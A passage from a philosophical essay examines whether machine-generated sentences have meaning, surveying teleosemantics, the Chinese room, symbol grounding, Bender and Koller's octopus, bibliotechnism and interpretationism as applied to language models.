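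Millikan looks at both the producer of a signal and its consumer. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive. Diving helped ancestral beavers when there was danger at the place and time of the slap, so the slap represents danger there and then. If there is no danger, the slap is false and the beavers waste energy. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, makes the same point about monkeys that climb trees at one alarm call and look up at another. A call is true when the response to it would help the monkeys survive.

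Millikan and Neander disagree about what a frog's visual signal means when the frog snaps at a small, dark, moving thing. Millikan concludes from how the frog uses the signal that it means "frog food", so a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. Neander argues that the meaning depends on what the frog's visual system evolved to respond to. The eye can't detect nutrition, so the signal means something like "small, dark, moving thing", which is true of the pellet. The frog can still be wrong on Neander's view, for example if damage to part of its brain makes it try to catch the experimenter's hand.

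A new thought has no history of selection of its own, so the thought of Vulcan again seems to have no content. Millikan's honeybee example suggests an answer. A returning bee dances to show other bees where to find nectar, and the direction and length of one part of the dance correspond to the direction and distance of the food. A bee may perform a combination of direction and length that no bee has performed before, but the same rule still determines where it sends the others. Millikan (1989) calls the function of such an item "derived" because it comes from the function of the mechanism that produced the item. A dance that sends the bees to a bare field therefore still has definite content, even though there is no nectar there.

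It is much harder to explain how a hypothesis about a planet gets its content than how a bee's dance does. David Papineau could say that basic beliefs and desires give concepts their content and that people can then recombine those concepts, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this idea would need more detailed work to be convincing.

Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment more directly challenges the view that content depends on history. By chance, particles form an exact physical copy of Davidson. Swampman greets Davidson's friends and makes the same jokes, but natural selection never shaped him and he has never learned anything. Standard forms of teleosemantics therefore imply that his words and brain states have no content. Most people find this hard to accept. Millikan and Neander answer that our intuitions about such a strange case are mistaken, just as people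 in 1700 might wrongly have thought that there could be water without H₂O. If they are right, no amount of conversation could tell us whether a speaker means anything, because two speakers could be physically identical and differ only in their pasts.

### Content from reasoning

According to conceptual-role theories, a thought's content depends on its role in a person's thinking, including what leads to it and what follows from it. If Vulcan orbits inside Mercury, it should sometimes cross the face of the Sun, and observers might see it during a total eclipse. On this view, someone who can make these inferences understands the sentence "Vulcan orbits inside Mercury" even if there is no such planet. These theories also suit "not" and "plus", which are awkward for causal theories because negation and addition don't cause anything.

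But Leverrier's reasoning about Vulcan changed whenever he revised its orbit. If every change in reasoning changes the content, then two astronomers who disagree about the orbit aren't talking about the same hypothesis. A theorist can avoid this by counting only some inferences, but then has to say which ones. The theorist also has to explain, when someone habitually reasons badly about planets, why the inferences count as mistakes about planets rather than correct inferences about something else.

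Suppose another solar system is just like ours except that it has an innermost planet called Vulcan. Its Leverrier might reason exactly like ours, yet his word "Vulcan" would refer to a planet and our Leverrier's would not. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, defended a theory that allows for this difference by giving meaning two parts, a role inside the head and a relation to the world outside. The word has the same role in both Leverriers' heads but a different relation to the world.

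### Does a mistake show that a system represents?

Many philosophers think that something can represent only if it can also misrepresent. A tree stump with twelve rings can't be wrong about the tree's age. If one bad summer left no ring, the mistake is made by the person who counts the rings and gets the age wrong. Misrepresenting is a way of representing, so anything that misrepresents must also represent. A machine's errors could therefore be better evidence of representation than its successes.

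The inference only works if the error really is a misrepresentation. A failing heart malfunctions, but it isn't about anything. Even Millikan claims only that having a function is necessary for being about something, not sufficient. *Getting it Wrong* (2025) argues that cells and bacteria make mistakes without being conscious of themselves or able to reflect on what they do. BSPS's *To Err Is (Not Only) Human* adds the examples of a hen that tries to hatch a golf ball and a cat that pounces on a shrew, mistaking it for a mouse, and then spits it out. On this account, an animal's own nature sets the standard it fails to meet, so the hen would be making a mistake even if nobody had ever seen her.

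Machines may be different. *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) describes a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. When it accepts a metal slug, we say it has made a mistake. The machine is then moved to Panama, where standard vending machines could not distinguish the quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 from American quarters. If its new owner chose it to accept the local coins, accepting an American quarter now counts as a mistake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. What counts as an error depends on what the machine's owners want from it, so its errors don't show that it has any original intentionality.

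The word-pair program from the previous section is simpler still. If it prints "the dog chased the bird" when no dog did, a reader can call the sentence false. But the program followed its counts correctly, and no standard of its own requires it to report what dogs do. A false sentence is therefore weak evidence that its producer misrepresented anything. The cat's behaviour is better evidence, because the cat rejects the shrew without anyone telling it to. Even that isn't conclusive, since an engineer could build a coin machine that weighs every coin twice and returns the slugs it had accepted.

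But Dennett thinks the same is true of people. Suppose someone who has only ever seen horses travels to a planet where another species looks just like horses. The traveller sees one of these animals and thinks "horse". Fodor and Dretske would insist that there is a fact about whether this is a false belief about a horse or a true one about the local animal. Dennett denies that there is any fact beyond what we can settle by asking what the traveller's mental state is for.

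If he is right, we can't dismiss a machine's errors merely because they depend on interpretation, since ours do too. Anyone who wants to treat people differently needs another reason. One may be that natural selection gave us our functions, in which case we have to ask whether training can do the same for a machine. Another may be that experience gives our thoughts their content, as some philosophers believe.

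## Can manipulating symbols or learning from text give a system meanings of its own?

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In a typical story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger say no, though the story never mentions it. Schank's programs could answer such questions too, because their makers had given them information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the programs literally understood the stories. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, replied that they understood nothing, and that running a program is never enough for intentionality. If he was right, a machine can produce new statements without original intentionality, and step 3 of the argument fails.

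### The Chinese room

Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which are just squiggles to him, and rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in more Chinese, and he follows the rules and passes Chinese back. He doesn't know that they regard some of the batches as a story and questions about it, or that they take what he returns for answers. Even if the rules were so good that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's, he wouldn't know what a single word meant. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't know what the words mean either.

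The kind of understanding at issue is linguistic: knowing, for example, that the Chinese word for hamburger refers to hamburgers. Searle's target was "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands and has other mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reconstructs the reasoning roughly like this:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that gives an understanding of Chinese to any system that runs it.
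2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

In 1984 Searle added a more general argument. Programs are purely formal, meaning they work on the shapes of symbols (syntax), while minds have contents (semantics). Syntax isn't enough for semantics, so no program is enough for a mind. SIUE's *Searle*, a set of lecture notes on the argument, explains that the claim about syntax might seem undeniable because the same system of symbols has endlessly many possible interpretations. For example, a column of numbers that obeys certain rules could record temperatures, prices or the moves of a game.

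Searle thought that some machines can think, because brains are machines and brains think. He allowed that something with a different chemistry might also have intentionality if it had causal powers equal to the brain's.

### Three replies and Searle's answers

Perhaps the most common reply is that the man is only one part of a larger system, and that the whole system, including the rules and the scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The entire system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

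Jack Copeland thinks this answer confuses a person with the person's parts. Modules in our brains may solve the equations that let us catch a cricket ball, though most of us couldn't solve them ourselves. David Cole makes a related point by imagining that someone outside asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers won't describe Searle's height or Searle's breakfast. So if running the program creates anyone who understands Chinese, it isn't Searle, and we can't learn anything about that person from his ignorance of Chinese. This doesn't prove that such a person exists, but it weakens the inference that running the program produces no understanding because the man doesn't understand Chinese.

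According to the robot reply, the computer needs a body. With a camera and limbs, it could connect the word for hamburger with hamburgers. Searle noted that this concedes that symbol manipulation is not enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and sees only more squiggles. Jerry Fodor objected that a man in the robot's head may be the wrong kind of causal link between symbols and things, which doesn't show that every kind is wrong. The theories in the previous section support Fodor. On Millikan's account, a honeybee's dance is about nectar because of what the dance is for, and no part of the bee has to know that. Searle's answer to the robot reply works only if something inside the robot must know what its symbols stand for.

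Others proposed a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responded by imagining a man who operates a system of water pipes, opening and shutting valves by following rules. Each connection stands for a synapse, and the right Chinese answers come out at the end of the pipes. Searle said that neither the man nor the plumbing understands Chinese, because the pipes copy only the formal pattern of the firings and not the brain's power to cause mental states.

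Paul and Patricia Churchland compared this with a man who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and decides that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. Our intuitions about pipes may be just as poor a guide. Zenon Pylyshyn imagined replacing someone's brain cells one by one with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. The person would go on talking as before but, if Searle was right, would eventually stop meaning anything by it. Searle never specified which of the brain's powers the chips would lack.

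In David Chalmers's parody of the argument about syntax, recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't enough to make a cake. A program does nothing until it runs, but a running computer is a physical system with causes and effects, some of which may reach the outside world. The Chinese room shows that whoever carries out the steps can produce good answers without understanding them, but it doesn't rule out a computer having states with original content.

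### A sentence nobody has written before

Suppose the man in Searle's Chinese room produces a sentence that nobody has ever written. He won't notice, because he followed the rules as usual, and he understands the new sentence no better than the old ones. Searle's argument doesn't depend on the answers being familiar, so if it works at all, it works for novel statements too.

But novelty does cause trouble for another of Searle's claims, that whatever intentionality computers seem to have exists only in the minds of their programmers and users. That claim fits Block's table of conversations, where a programmer thought of every reply. It also fits Schank's programs, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts with language models. Schank's team built its program by hand, and the sentence or two it produced about restaurants could rarely surprise them, whereas a language model can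 write many paragraphs that its makers did not anticipate. If no programmer ever had the thought that a new sentence expresses, only readers can supply it. Until someone reads the sentence, it would then have no content beyond what its words already mean in Chinese.

A newsletter essay, Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things*, argues that language models escape Searle's Chinese room argument for a different reason. Searle's rules convert squiggles directly into other squiggles, whereas a language model in training builds a kind of map on which words with related meanings lie close together. In the essay's simplified example, animals have coordinates for deadliness and speed, so a rattlesnake is at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10). A real model uses thousands of unlabelled dimensions. This is an important difference from Schank's programs, but Searle could put the map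 in the room. The man would look up long lists of numbers instead of squiggles, multiply and add them as instructed, and still have no idea that any of them concerned tigers. The map relates words to one another, which leaves open how any of them relate to actual tigers.

### Harnad's dictionary

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese would look up one string of symbols and find only more symbols to look up, without end. Harnad thought learning this way would be very hard for someone studying Chinese as a second language, and impossible for someone who had no language yet. Codebreakers have managed something like the first task, but they already had a language and a lifetime's knowledge of the world.

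Patterns in a set of symbols can greatly narrow down its possible interpretations, so the claim that the symbols can mean anything needs qualifying. For example, a simple substitution cipher in an alphabetic language usually has only one readable solution once it is about twenty letters long. But a solution is readable only to someone who knows what the decoded words mean, and the dictionary learner doesn't.

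Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that Searle asked whether the machine understands, while Harnad asked how a machine's symbols could have meaning without an outside interpreter. Harnad thought a hybrid system could solve this problem. A neural network would learn to sort sensory input into categories, such as horses and striped things, and the names of those categories would serve as basic symbols. The system could then combine these symbols to define further words. Someone who had seen horses and stripes, but never a zebra, could recognise one from the description "a horse with stripes".

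This solution allows content about things the system has never met and things that don't exist. "Unicorn" works in the same way as "zebra", and "a planet inside Mercury's orbit" isn't much harder. Only a few words need direct contact with the world. Harnad and his colleagues analysed dictionaries in 2016 and found that about 1% of the words were enough to define all the others.

A system that learns only from text lacks direct contact even for that 1%. In a 2024 paper on ChatGPT, Harnad argued that it doesn't understand, because it has no senses to connect its words to what they refer to. He admitted he was surprised by how much it could do, and said that nobody really knows how it does it. He guessed that language on a huge scale has regularities of its own that partly make up for the missing contact.

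### The octopus, the catapult and the bear

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) applied the grounding problem to language models, by which they meant systems trained only to predict text. They defined meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents (what speakers try to get across), and M contains the pairs (*e*, *i*) in which someone can use *e* to convey *i*. For instance, someone might say "It's stuffy in here" to get a window opened. They defined understanding as recovering *i* from *e*. They argued that a system that has only ever received expressions has no way to learn which intents go with them.

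Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and telegraph each other through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and in time it learns to predict how B will answer A. It also notices that certain words turn up in similar contexts. But it has never seen the things the islanders talk about, so it couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects. One day the lonely octopus cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

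As long as A is only chatting about her day, the octopus may succeed in passing as B. Bender and Koller allow that it could produce new sentences of the kind B used to write, so they don't think new wording requires any grasp of meaning. The word-pair program supports their view.

Then A invents a coconut catapult. She sends B detailed instructions and asks how it went and what could be improved. The octopus can't build one because it doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. It may have noticed that these words occur in the same sort of messages as "nail" and "mango", and that B often replied "Cool idea, great job!" to those messages, so it sends that reply. A may be satisfied, but only because she assumes that somebody meant it. A real suggestion would be a conjecture about a device that nobody on either island has discussed before, for example that a longer arm would throw the coconut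 farther.

Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and begs B to tell her how to make a weapon. A reply like "Cool idea, great job!" wouldn't help her. The octopus needs a plan that fits these sticks and this bear, and Bender and Koller say it would fail the Turing test here. They gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and the output was "You're not going to get away with this!"

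The octopus might be able to learn what a catapult is, though the bear story suggests otherwise. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that the octopus carries information about the catapult, since it can predict what each islander will say about it. Whether internal representations of the catapult guide those predictions is an open question, but a capable enough octopus could form hypotheses about how the messages were produced. It might suppose that there are hard, heavy things that fall from trees, because this would explain much of what the islanders write. Leverrier made the same kind of inference, an abduction, but he already knew what a planet was.

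### What happens when a model can answer?

GPT-2's reply is long out of date. A chatbot of 2026 will give A relevant advice about the bear and suggest changes to her catapult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that ChatGPT also readily explains the difference between a hamburger and the word "hamburger", Searle's favourite test word. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy 2024) describes Bender and Koller as claiming that harder questions would necessarily expose the octopus. Taken as a prediction about chatbots, that claim has failed, at least for questions like these.

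Two things limit what this success shows. First, people have written a great deal about surviving bear attacks, and since 2020 about the coconut catapult too, so a model's answers may draw more on its training text than the octopus's could. Second, the makers of today's chatbots also train them on people's ratings of their answers, and often on images. The chatbots are therefore not language models in Bender and Koller's sense, and their success doesn't show what text alone can teach. A better test would be to invent a device that nobody has described, change one detail at a time, and see whether the model's advice changes as it should.

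Bender answered in 2023 with a new thought experiment. You know no Thai, and you are in the National Library of Thailand with unlimited time, but someone has removed every book with pictures or with text in another language. You could learn which marks tend to follow which, and perhaps even write passable Thai. Bender argued that you would never learn what it meant, and that any way of getting started, such as finding an illustrated encyclopedia, would bring in something besides the text. Because the learner is now a person, the argument no longer faces the worry that an octopus lacks the right kind of intelligence. It also implies that a model's fluent answers, however useful, aren't evidence that it understands.

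Under Bender and Koller's definition, a system with access only to form lacks understanding whatever it answers, so it is hard to say what the bear attack in their octopus story is meant to test. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) treats the story as a behavioural test, in which a system understands language if it seems to do so to an average questioner in an unrestricted imitation game. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail because it had not learned meaning. If a system trained on text alone gave A good advice about the bear, either it would have learned some meaning after all or good advice about a new situation wouldn't require any.

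*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) avoids this choice by separating two abilities. It grants that a model trained only on text couldn't recognise a real bear or a pair of sticks, or do anything with them, but argues that the model could in principle master language much as people do.

### Meaning without contact

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022, using a conceptual-role theory of content, that this mastery could itself be a kind of meaning. If that theory is right, we have to look at how a model's internal states relate to one another to tell whether they have meaning, and the fact that it learned from text doesn't settle the question. Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, borrows two of their examples, "perpetual motion machine" and "king of San Francisco". People know what these terms mean, though nobody learned them by encountering one.

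This theory easily allows for content about absent things. The idea of a coconut catapult needs only suitable connections to the ideas of ropes, levers, weights and throwing, whether or not anyone has built or written about one. But the case of the two Leverriers in different solar systems showed that a role can't supply reference by itself. Borchmann, who follows the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, also concedes that although most words can be defined by other words, a few must be taken as self-evident. Harnad's question was where those few get their meaning.

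The whole pattern of relations might fit the world in only one way, just as an unlabelled street map may match only one town if it has enough streets. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that some philosophers have offered such correspondences as an answer to the octopus argument. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) gives the octopus a store of images as well. Once it has worked out how to line up the islanders' words with the images, it can use the alignment to picture a coconut it has never seen, which would help it pick one out of the row of objects. An octopus with images has learned from more than text, so this version doesn't help a system that has only the cable, but it does show how a system with a little contact with the world could represent things it has never encountered, as with Harnad's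 zebra.

Chalmers argued in 2023 that thought doesn't require the senses. He defended the possibility of a "pure thinker", a being that has never sensed anything but can still think, for example about mathematics or its own existence. In the eleventh century, Avicenna imagined a similar case, a man created floating in the air with no sensations who would still know that he existed. If pure thinkers are possible, a language model's lack of senses leaves open whether it can think. A pure thinker could have new thoughts about a number larger than any that people have written down, but it is much less clear how it could think about coconuts. A language model has an advantage here, because it receives text written by people who had seen coconuts.

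### Functions from training

Coelho Mollo and Millière make use of that advantage. Language models compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers, and training shapes those lists to reflect how people use words. They aren't arbitrary labels like Schank's symbols. Even so, we can ask what connects a vector to anything outside the text, and this is the vector grounding problem. Researchers often run together five different things under the name of grounding. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, explains them in more detail, and here they are applied to coconuts:

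| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | An internal state and a thing in the world | A model's state and actual coconuts |
| Sensorimotor | A word and perception or action | "Coconut" and the feel of cracking one |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Coconut", "palm" and "shell" |
| Communicative | A speaker and a listener | Two people checking that they mean the same fruit |
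| Epistemic | A word and stored knowledge | "Coconut" and the fact that coconuts float |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. Such grounding has two conditions, both taken from the theories of Dretske and Millikan. A state must carry information about something in the world, and it must have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information.

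Text can meet the first condition, because what people write about coconuts depends partly on what coconuts are like. The second is harder to meet, because training on next-word prediction favours states that help predict text, and their function might have to do only with text. This is why Coelho Mollo and Millière emphasise reinforcement learning from human feedback, the later stage of training that rewards answers people prefer. If raters prefer true answers, this stage preserves states because they track the world. A model could then have content of its own without a camera or a body, and a camera wouldn't guarantee it. They don't claim that such a model understands anything.

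Because raters reward answers that seem true to them, it is unclear what the model's states indicate, just as it is unclear what the magnets in Dretske's bacteria indicate. The states might have the function of indicating what coconuts are like, or only of indicating what a rater will accept, and these can differ whenever the rater can't check the answer.

Whether a model can represent things absent from its training text depends largely on what the training selected. If it favoured particular facts one at a time, a state "about" the catapult has no function and so no content. If it favoured a general way of turning descriptions into states that track what they describe, a new state can get its function from that, as a new bee dance does. The model could then represent the catapult. It might also represent a made-up journal article, in which case it would be misrepresenting something and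 not merely producing a string that readers find false.

### Referential profiles

Rhee accepts most of this but thinks it is misleading to picture reference as a link between one word and one thing. People can refer to Napoleon without having met him, and we judge whether they do by how they use the name, which corrections they accept, and whom they distinguish him from. Rhee calls this pattern of use a referential profile. "Paris" has one profile as the capital of France and another as a town in Texas, and the surrounding words determine which is relevant.

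In Rhee's account, a model acquires these profiles by training on human writing. Suppose the text is "Paris is the capital of France" and, after "of", the model gives "France" a probability of 0.6 and "Texas" 0.1. The error signal for each word's score is the word's probability, minus 1 if that word comes next, so it is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 for "France" and 0.1 for "Texas". Training adjusts the parameters in the opposite direction, which raises the score for "France" and lowers the score for "Texas". In a sentence about Paris, Texas, the adjustment would go the other way. After very many such adjustments, the parameters preserve distinctions that people first drew by dealing with the places themselves. Rhee regards this as a derivative kind of reference and denies that it amounts to human understanding.

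Of these accounts, Rhee's leaves the least room for things missing from the training text. Rhee argues that a single occurrence is not enough to form a lasting profile, so something that nobody has mentioned can't have one. The model can still combine the profiles of "coconut", "rope" and "catapult". On this view, when the model hallucinates, it has often activated or continued a profile that doesn't fit the context. But repetition can't be necessary for every new name. If A writes "I've called it the Flinger", B can ask about the Flinger in the next message, and so can a language model when the name has appeared only once, in its prompt.

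## Do a machine's new sentences mean anything, and where does the meaning come from?

B can talk about the Flinger because A built it and gave it that name. Language models also write sentences nobody has written before, and sometimes make up names of their own. If a model has no intentions, it is hard to see how these sentences and names could mean anything. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explain how the new sentences could get their meaning from older texts, but argue that this explanation fails for some of the new names.

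They begin with the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that language models are a "cultural technology" like libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people already know. Their version, which they call bibliotechnism, adds that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

### Photocopies and blown sand

When a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the marks have basic meaning because an agent produced them directly. Lederman and Mahowald count anything with beliefs, desires and intentions as an agent. A printed copy of the page has derivative meaning, which it inherits from the biographer's marks through a chain of causes. Even if the page blows into a faulty photocopier that copies it by accident, "Shakespeare" on those copies still refers to the poet.

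A photocopier never writes anything new, so Lederman and Mahowald turn next to a program that picks single words at random from its training text. Each word it prints is a copy and has derivative meaning. Very rarely, the words will spell out "Shakespeare was born in 1564" by chance. Lederman and Mahowald judge that this sentence as a whole means nothing, because its words lack the "glue" that would bind them together. They compare it to sand that the wind has blown into the shape of a sentence.

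A program could find the names in a sentence and swap them for other names from its training text. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might print "Plato was born in 1564". That sentence is meaningful, even though it is false and perhaps nobody has ever thought it. The program took the name and the structure from different places, and people had produced both.

### What holds a new sentence together

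Grammar can't be the glue, because a sentence can be grammatical and still make no sense. Lederman and Mahowald's example is "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail". They suggest intelligibility instead. A string of words is intelligible in English if it is possible for someone to understand it in line with the conventions of English. Writing in the sand can be intelligible by luck, so they also require that the process carry intelligibility over from its sources to its output. They offer a rough test for this in two parts:

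1. If the training text were intelligible, would the program reliably produce intelligible text?
2. If the training text were not intelligible, would the program reliably produce text that isn't intelligible either?

Language models pass. Nearly everything they write is intelligible, and a model trained on gibberish would write gibberish.

The word-pair program passes the second part but fails the first. Only a quarter of its outputs are ordinary sentences with one verb, and the rest are fragments or run on. When it does write "the dog chased the bird", it picks "bird" only because it has just written "the", and the dog has nothing to do with it. Lederman and Mahowald think that short phrases from such programs may be meaningful but that longer sentences probably aren't. Their verdicts are as follows:

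| Producer | Single words | Whole new sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Photocopier | Meaningful | Produces none |
| Single-word program | Meaningful | Meaningless |
| Word-pair program | Meaningful | Probably meaningless |
| Name-swapping program | Meaningful | Meaningful |
| Language model | Meaningful | Meaningful |

The line between the last verdict and the word-pair verdict can't be sharp. A program that counts runs of three or five words produces intelligible text for longer than one that counts pairs, and nobody can say how long the runs must be before its sentences start to mean something. But no exact number of mistakes turns a carelessly copied book into nonsense either.

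If bibliotechnism is right about ordinary new sentences, the five-step argument fails at step 2. Such a sentence has content, but the model passed it on from people rather than supplying it. This also applies to fabrications, since "Shakespeare was born in 2023" is as intelligible as the truth.

### Marion Starlight

Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and state some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died by execution during the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald take the name to refer to Robespierre. If no text in the training data called Robespierre by that name, the name can't have inherited its reference from the data. This is novel reference, which seems to need an agent.

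"Marion Starlight" may not refer to Robespierre, though. Much of the description also fits Louis de Saint-Just and Georges Couthon, who sat on the same committee and were guillotined on the same day. If the name refers to Robespierre rather than one of them, it must be because the model had chosen him. But a model that doesn't write its choice down may not have made one. Someone could check by returning to the same point in the conversation many times and asking who Marion Starlight is. If the answers varied, the name probably didn't refer to anyone in particular when the model first used it.

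Their second example avoids this difficulty. A model draws a new picture with typed characters, names parts of it, and describes the picture using those names. Suppose it draws a lopsided house, calls the left-hand chimney "Plim" and writes that Plim leans outward. The chimney did not exist until the model drew it, so no earlier text could have mentioned it. Anyone can look at the picture and see whether the sentence is true.

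### Could people supply the reference?

A bibliotechnist who thinks these names refer has to find someone whose intentions make them refer. Those intentions can't come from the training text, but people are involved at four other points, and Lederman and Mahowald consider each.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's emphasis on human feedback suggests that the people who rate a model's answers during training might give its words their reference. But models without this training also produce text that seems meaningful. Lederman and Mahowald conjecture that such models could also invent names well enough, though they don't report testing this.

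The makers' intentions might be enough to give a machine's new sentences meaning. A precise thermometer can display a temperature that nobody has thought of, and the display still stands for that temperature because the makers intended all its readings to work that way. But suppose one team builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another team builds an identical model as a chatbot. It would be odd if "Plim" referred to a chimney only when the second team's model wrote it.

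Lederman and Mahowald argue that a new name produced by a model can refer even if the user doesn't intend it to refer to whatever the model goes on to describe. They imagine feeding a model random prompts, one of which happens to ask for a new name for a historical figure. Nobody intended anything by that prompt, but they think the name in the model's answer would still refer.

The remaining possible source of meaning is the reader, which they consider the bibliotechnist's best hope. In 2021 the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever proposed that a machine's words mean whatever would give an interpreter the most knowledge. On this view, writing made by the wind means nothing, because it is too random to teach anyone anything. But suppose a species of frog evolved to croak only on the night before rain, and the croak sounded like the English word "rain". The frog wouldn't be speaking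 English, even though a listener could learn about tomorrow's weather from it.

Each objection removes one source and leaves the others in place. Even when the prompt is random, the model still has makers, and perhaps readers. So the objections may show only that no single source is necessary, not that a name can refer when all of them are missing. To test that, we would have to imagine a model built only to score sentences, trained without human feedback and given a random prompt, whose answer nobody ever read. It is much less clear that "Marion Starlight" would refer to anyone in that case.

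### A new name with no bearer

Suppose someone asks a model who designed the town bridge, and it answers "Thomas Harker designed it", although no architect of that name ever existed. The sentence is intelligible and the model put it together in the usual way, so it has derivative meaning. The name refers to nobody, but the sentence can still have content, as with Vulcan.

Even if there were a real baker called Thomas Harker whom no text mentions, the model's answer would not be about him, because nothing connects it to him. Plim, by contrast, was in the picture when the model named it.

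Bibliotechnism therefore accounts for the invented architect more easily than for the chimney, because the architect's name has no reference to explain. A fabricated name is weaker evidence that a model has intentions than a new name that refers to something.

### Beliefs as the best explanation

On a standard theory, which Lederman and Mahowald take from Kripke, someone who introduces a name must intend to use it for a particular thing. If models have intentions, "Plim" is no more puzzling than a name a child gives to a doll. Lederman and Mahowald point out that interpretationism, a well-known theory of mind they associate with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, makes it fairly easy for a model to have intentions. On this theory, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it does.

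A good explanation makes accurate predictions, has power (it applies in a wide range of circumstances), and is tractable (its predictions are easy to work out). We could say that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground. This is easy to apply but has no power, because we have no independent way to tell when the apple wants to fall. If we say that a friend buys coffee because she wants some, we can predict that she won't want more after three cups and may want another tomorrow. Atomic physics would be more accurate, but nobody could use it to predict when she will want coffee.

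Suppose we tell a language model that Lu is a professor of French history, and it writes that Lu does research, teaches students and reads French. We could in principle explain this by the training text and billions of parameters, but it is far easier to suppose that the model has some general beliefs about professors and believes Lu is one. If the model adds, without evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard, attributing beliefs to it is still useful, because we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. If its answers on every subject contradicted one another, attributing beliefs to it would not help us predict anything, and an interpretationist would stop doing so.

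None of this requires consciousness or intelligence. Lederman and Mahowald note that on many theories of mind, rabbits, spiders and fish have beliefs too, and they doubt that language models are conscious. An interpretationist can therefore accept that a model understands a new statement, in the sense of having beliefs and intentions with that content, and still reject step 5.

### Is a useful explanation enough?

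Block's table of conversations is an awkward case for interpretationism. For an hour, we could predict the machine's replies very well by supposing that it has Aunt Bertha's beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald say we can explain ELIZA's behaviour better by treating it as a lookup table, because this predicts its blunders. But Block's machine makes no blunders, and its table is too vast for anyone to use to predict anything. An interpretationist could reply that the table runs out after an hour, whereas Aunt Bertha would carry on talking. Without such a reply, the interpretationist may have to accept that the machine has beliefs.

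Another worry is that the beliefs we find useful for prediction belong to somebody else. We can predict a recorded weather forecast from the forecaster's beliefs, but the recording has no beliefs. Perhaps a model writes sensibly about Lu only because people with beliefs about professors wrote its training text. This explanation is reasonable for professors but less so for Plim, because no author had a belief about that chimney. If the model keeps describing Plim correctly as the user alters the picture, we can't trace its success to what some person believed about Plim.

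Tractability also depends on who is making the predictions. A creature that could calculate the firing of every neuron in a human brain would not need to consider our beliefs to predict what we do, but few people would conclude that we have no beliefs.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, make the bolder claim that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands us when we ask for the capital of France. They then use assumptions about how mental states are connected to infer what other mental states it must have. They say their argument doesn't depend on functionalism, the view that what makes something a mental state is the role it plays.

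As part of their case, Cappelen and Dever attack two common sceptical arguments. The first is that a language model is "just autocomplete". They reply that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. A more careful sceptic might add that text prediction fully explains everything a model does. They answer that if "everything" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has conceded the point, and if it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed what needed proving. The second argument infers from a model's poor performance that it has no mind. They object that children make things up and wander off mid-conversation, yet nobody concludes that they have no thoughts. Aliens with perfect memories would be just as wrong to decide that people have no minds because we forget what happened 742 days ago.

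Both replies are fair, but they only remove bad reasons for denying that models have minds. Someone who doubts that ChatGPT understands questions will not accept "ChatGPT understood my question" as an observation. Ancient people might likewise have claimed to observe that an apple wanted to fall. Interpretationism at least gives us a way to settle such disputes, by asking how well the hypothesis predicts behavior.

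### The argument from missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that most machine text lacks even derivative meaning. Their premises are that a speaker's words have literal meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models can't have those intentions.

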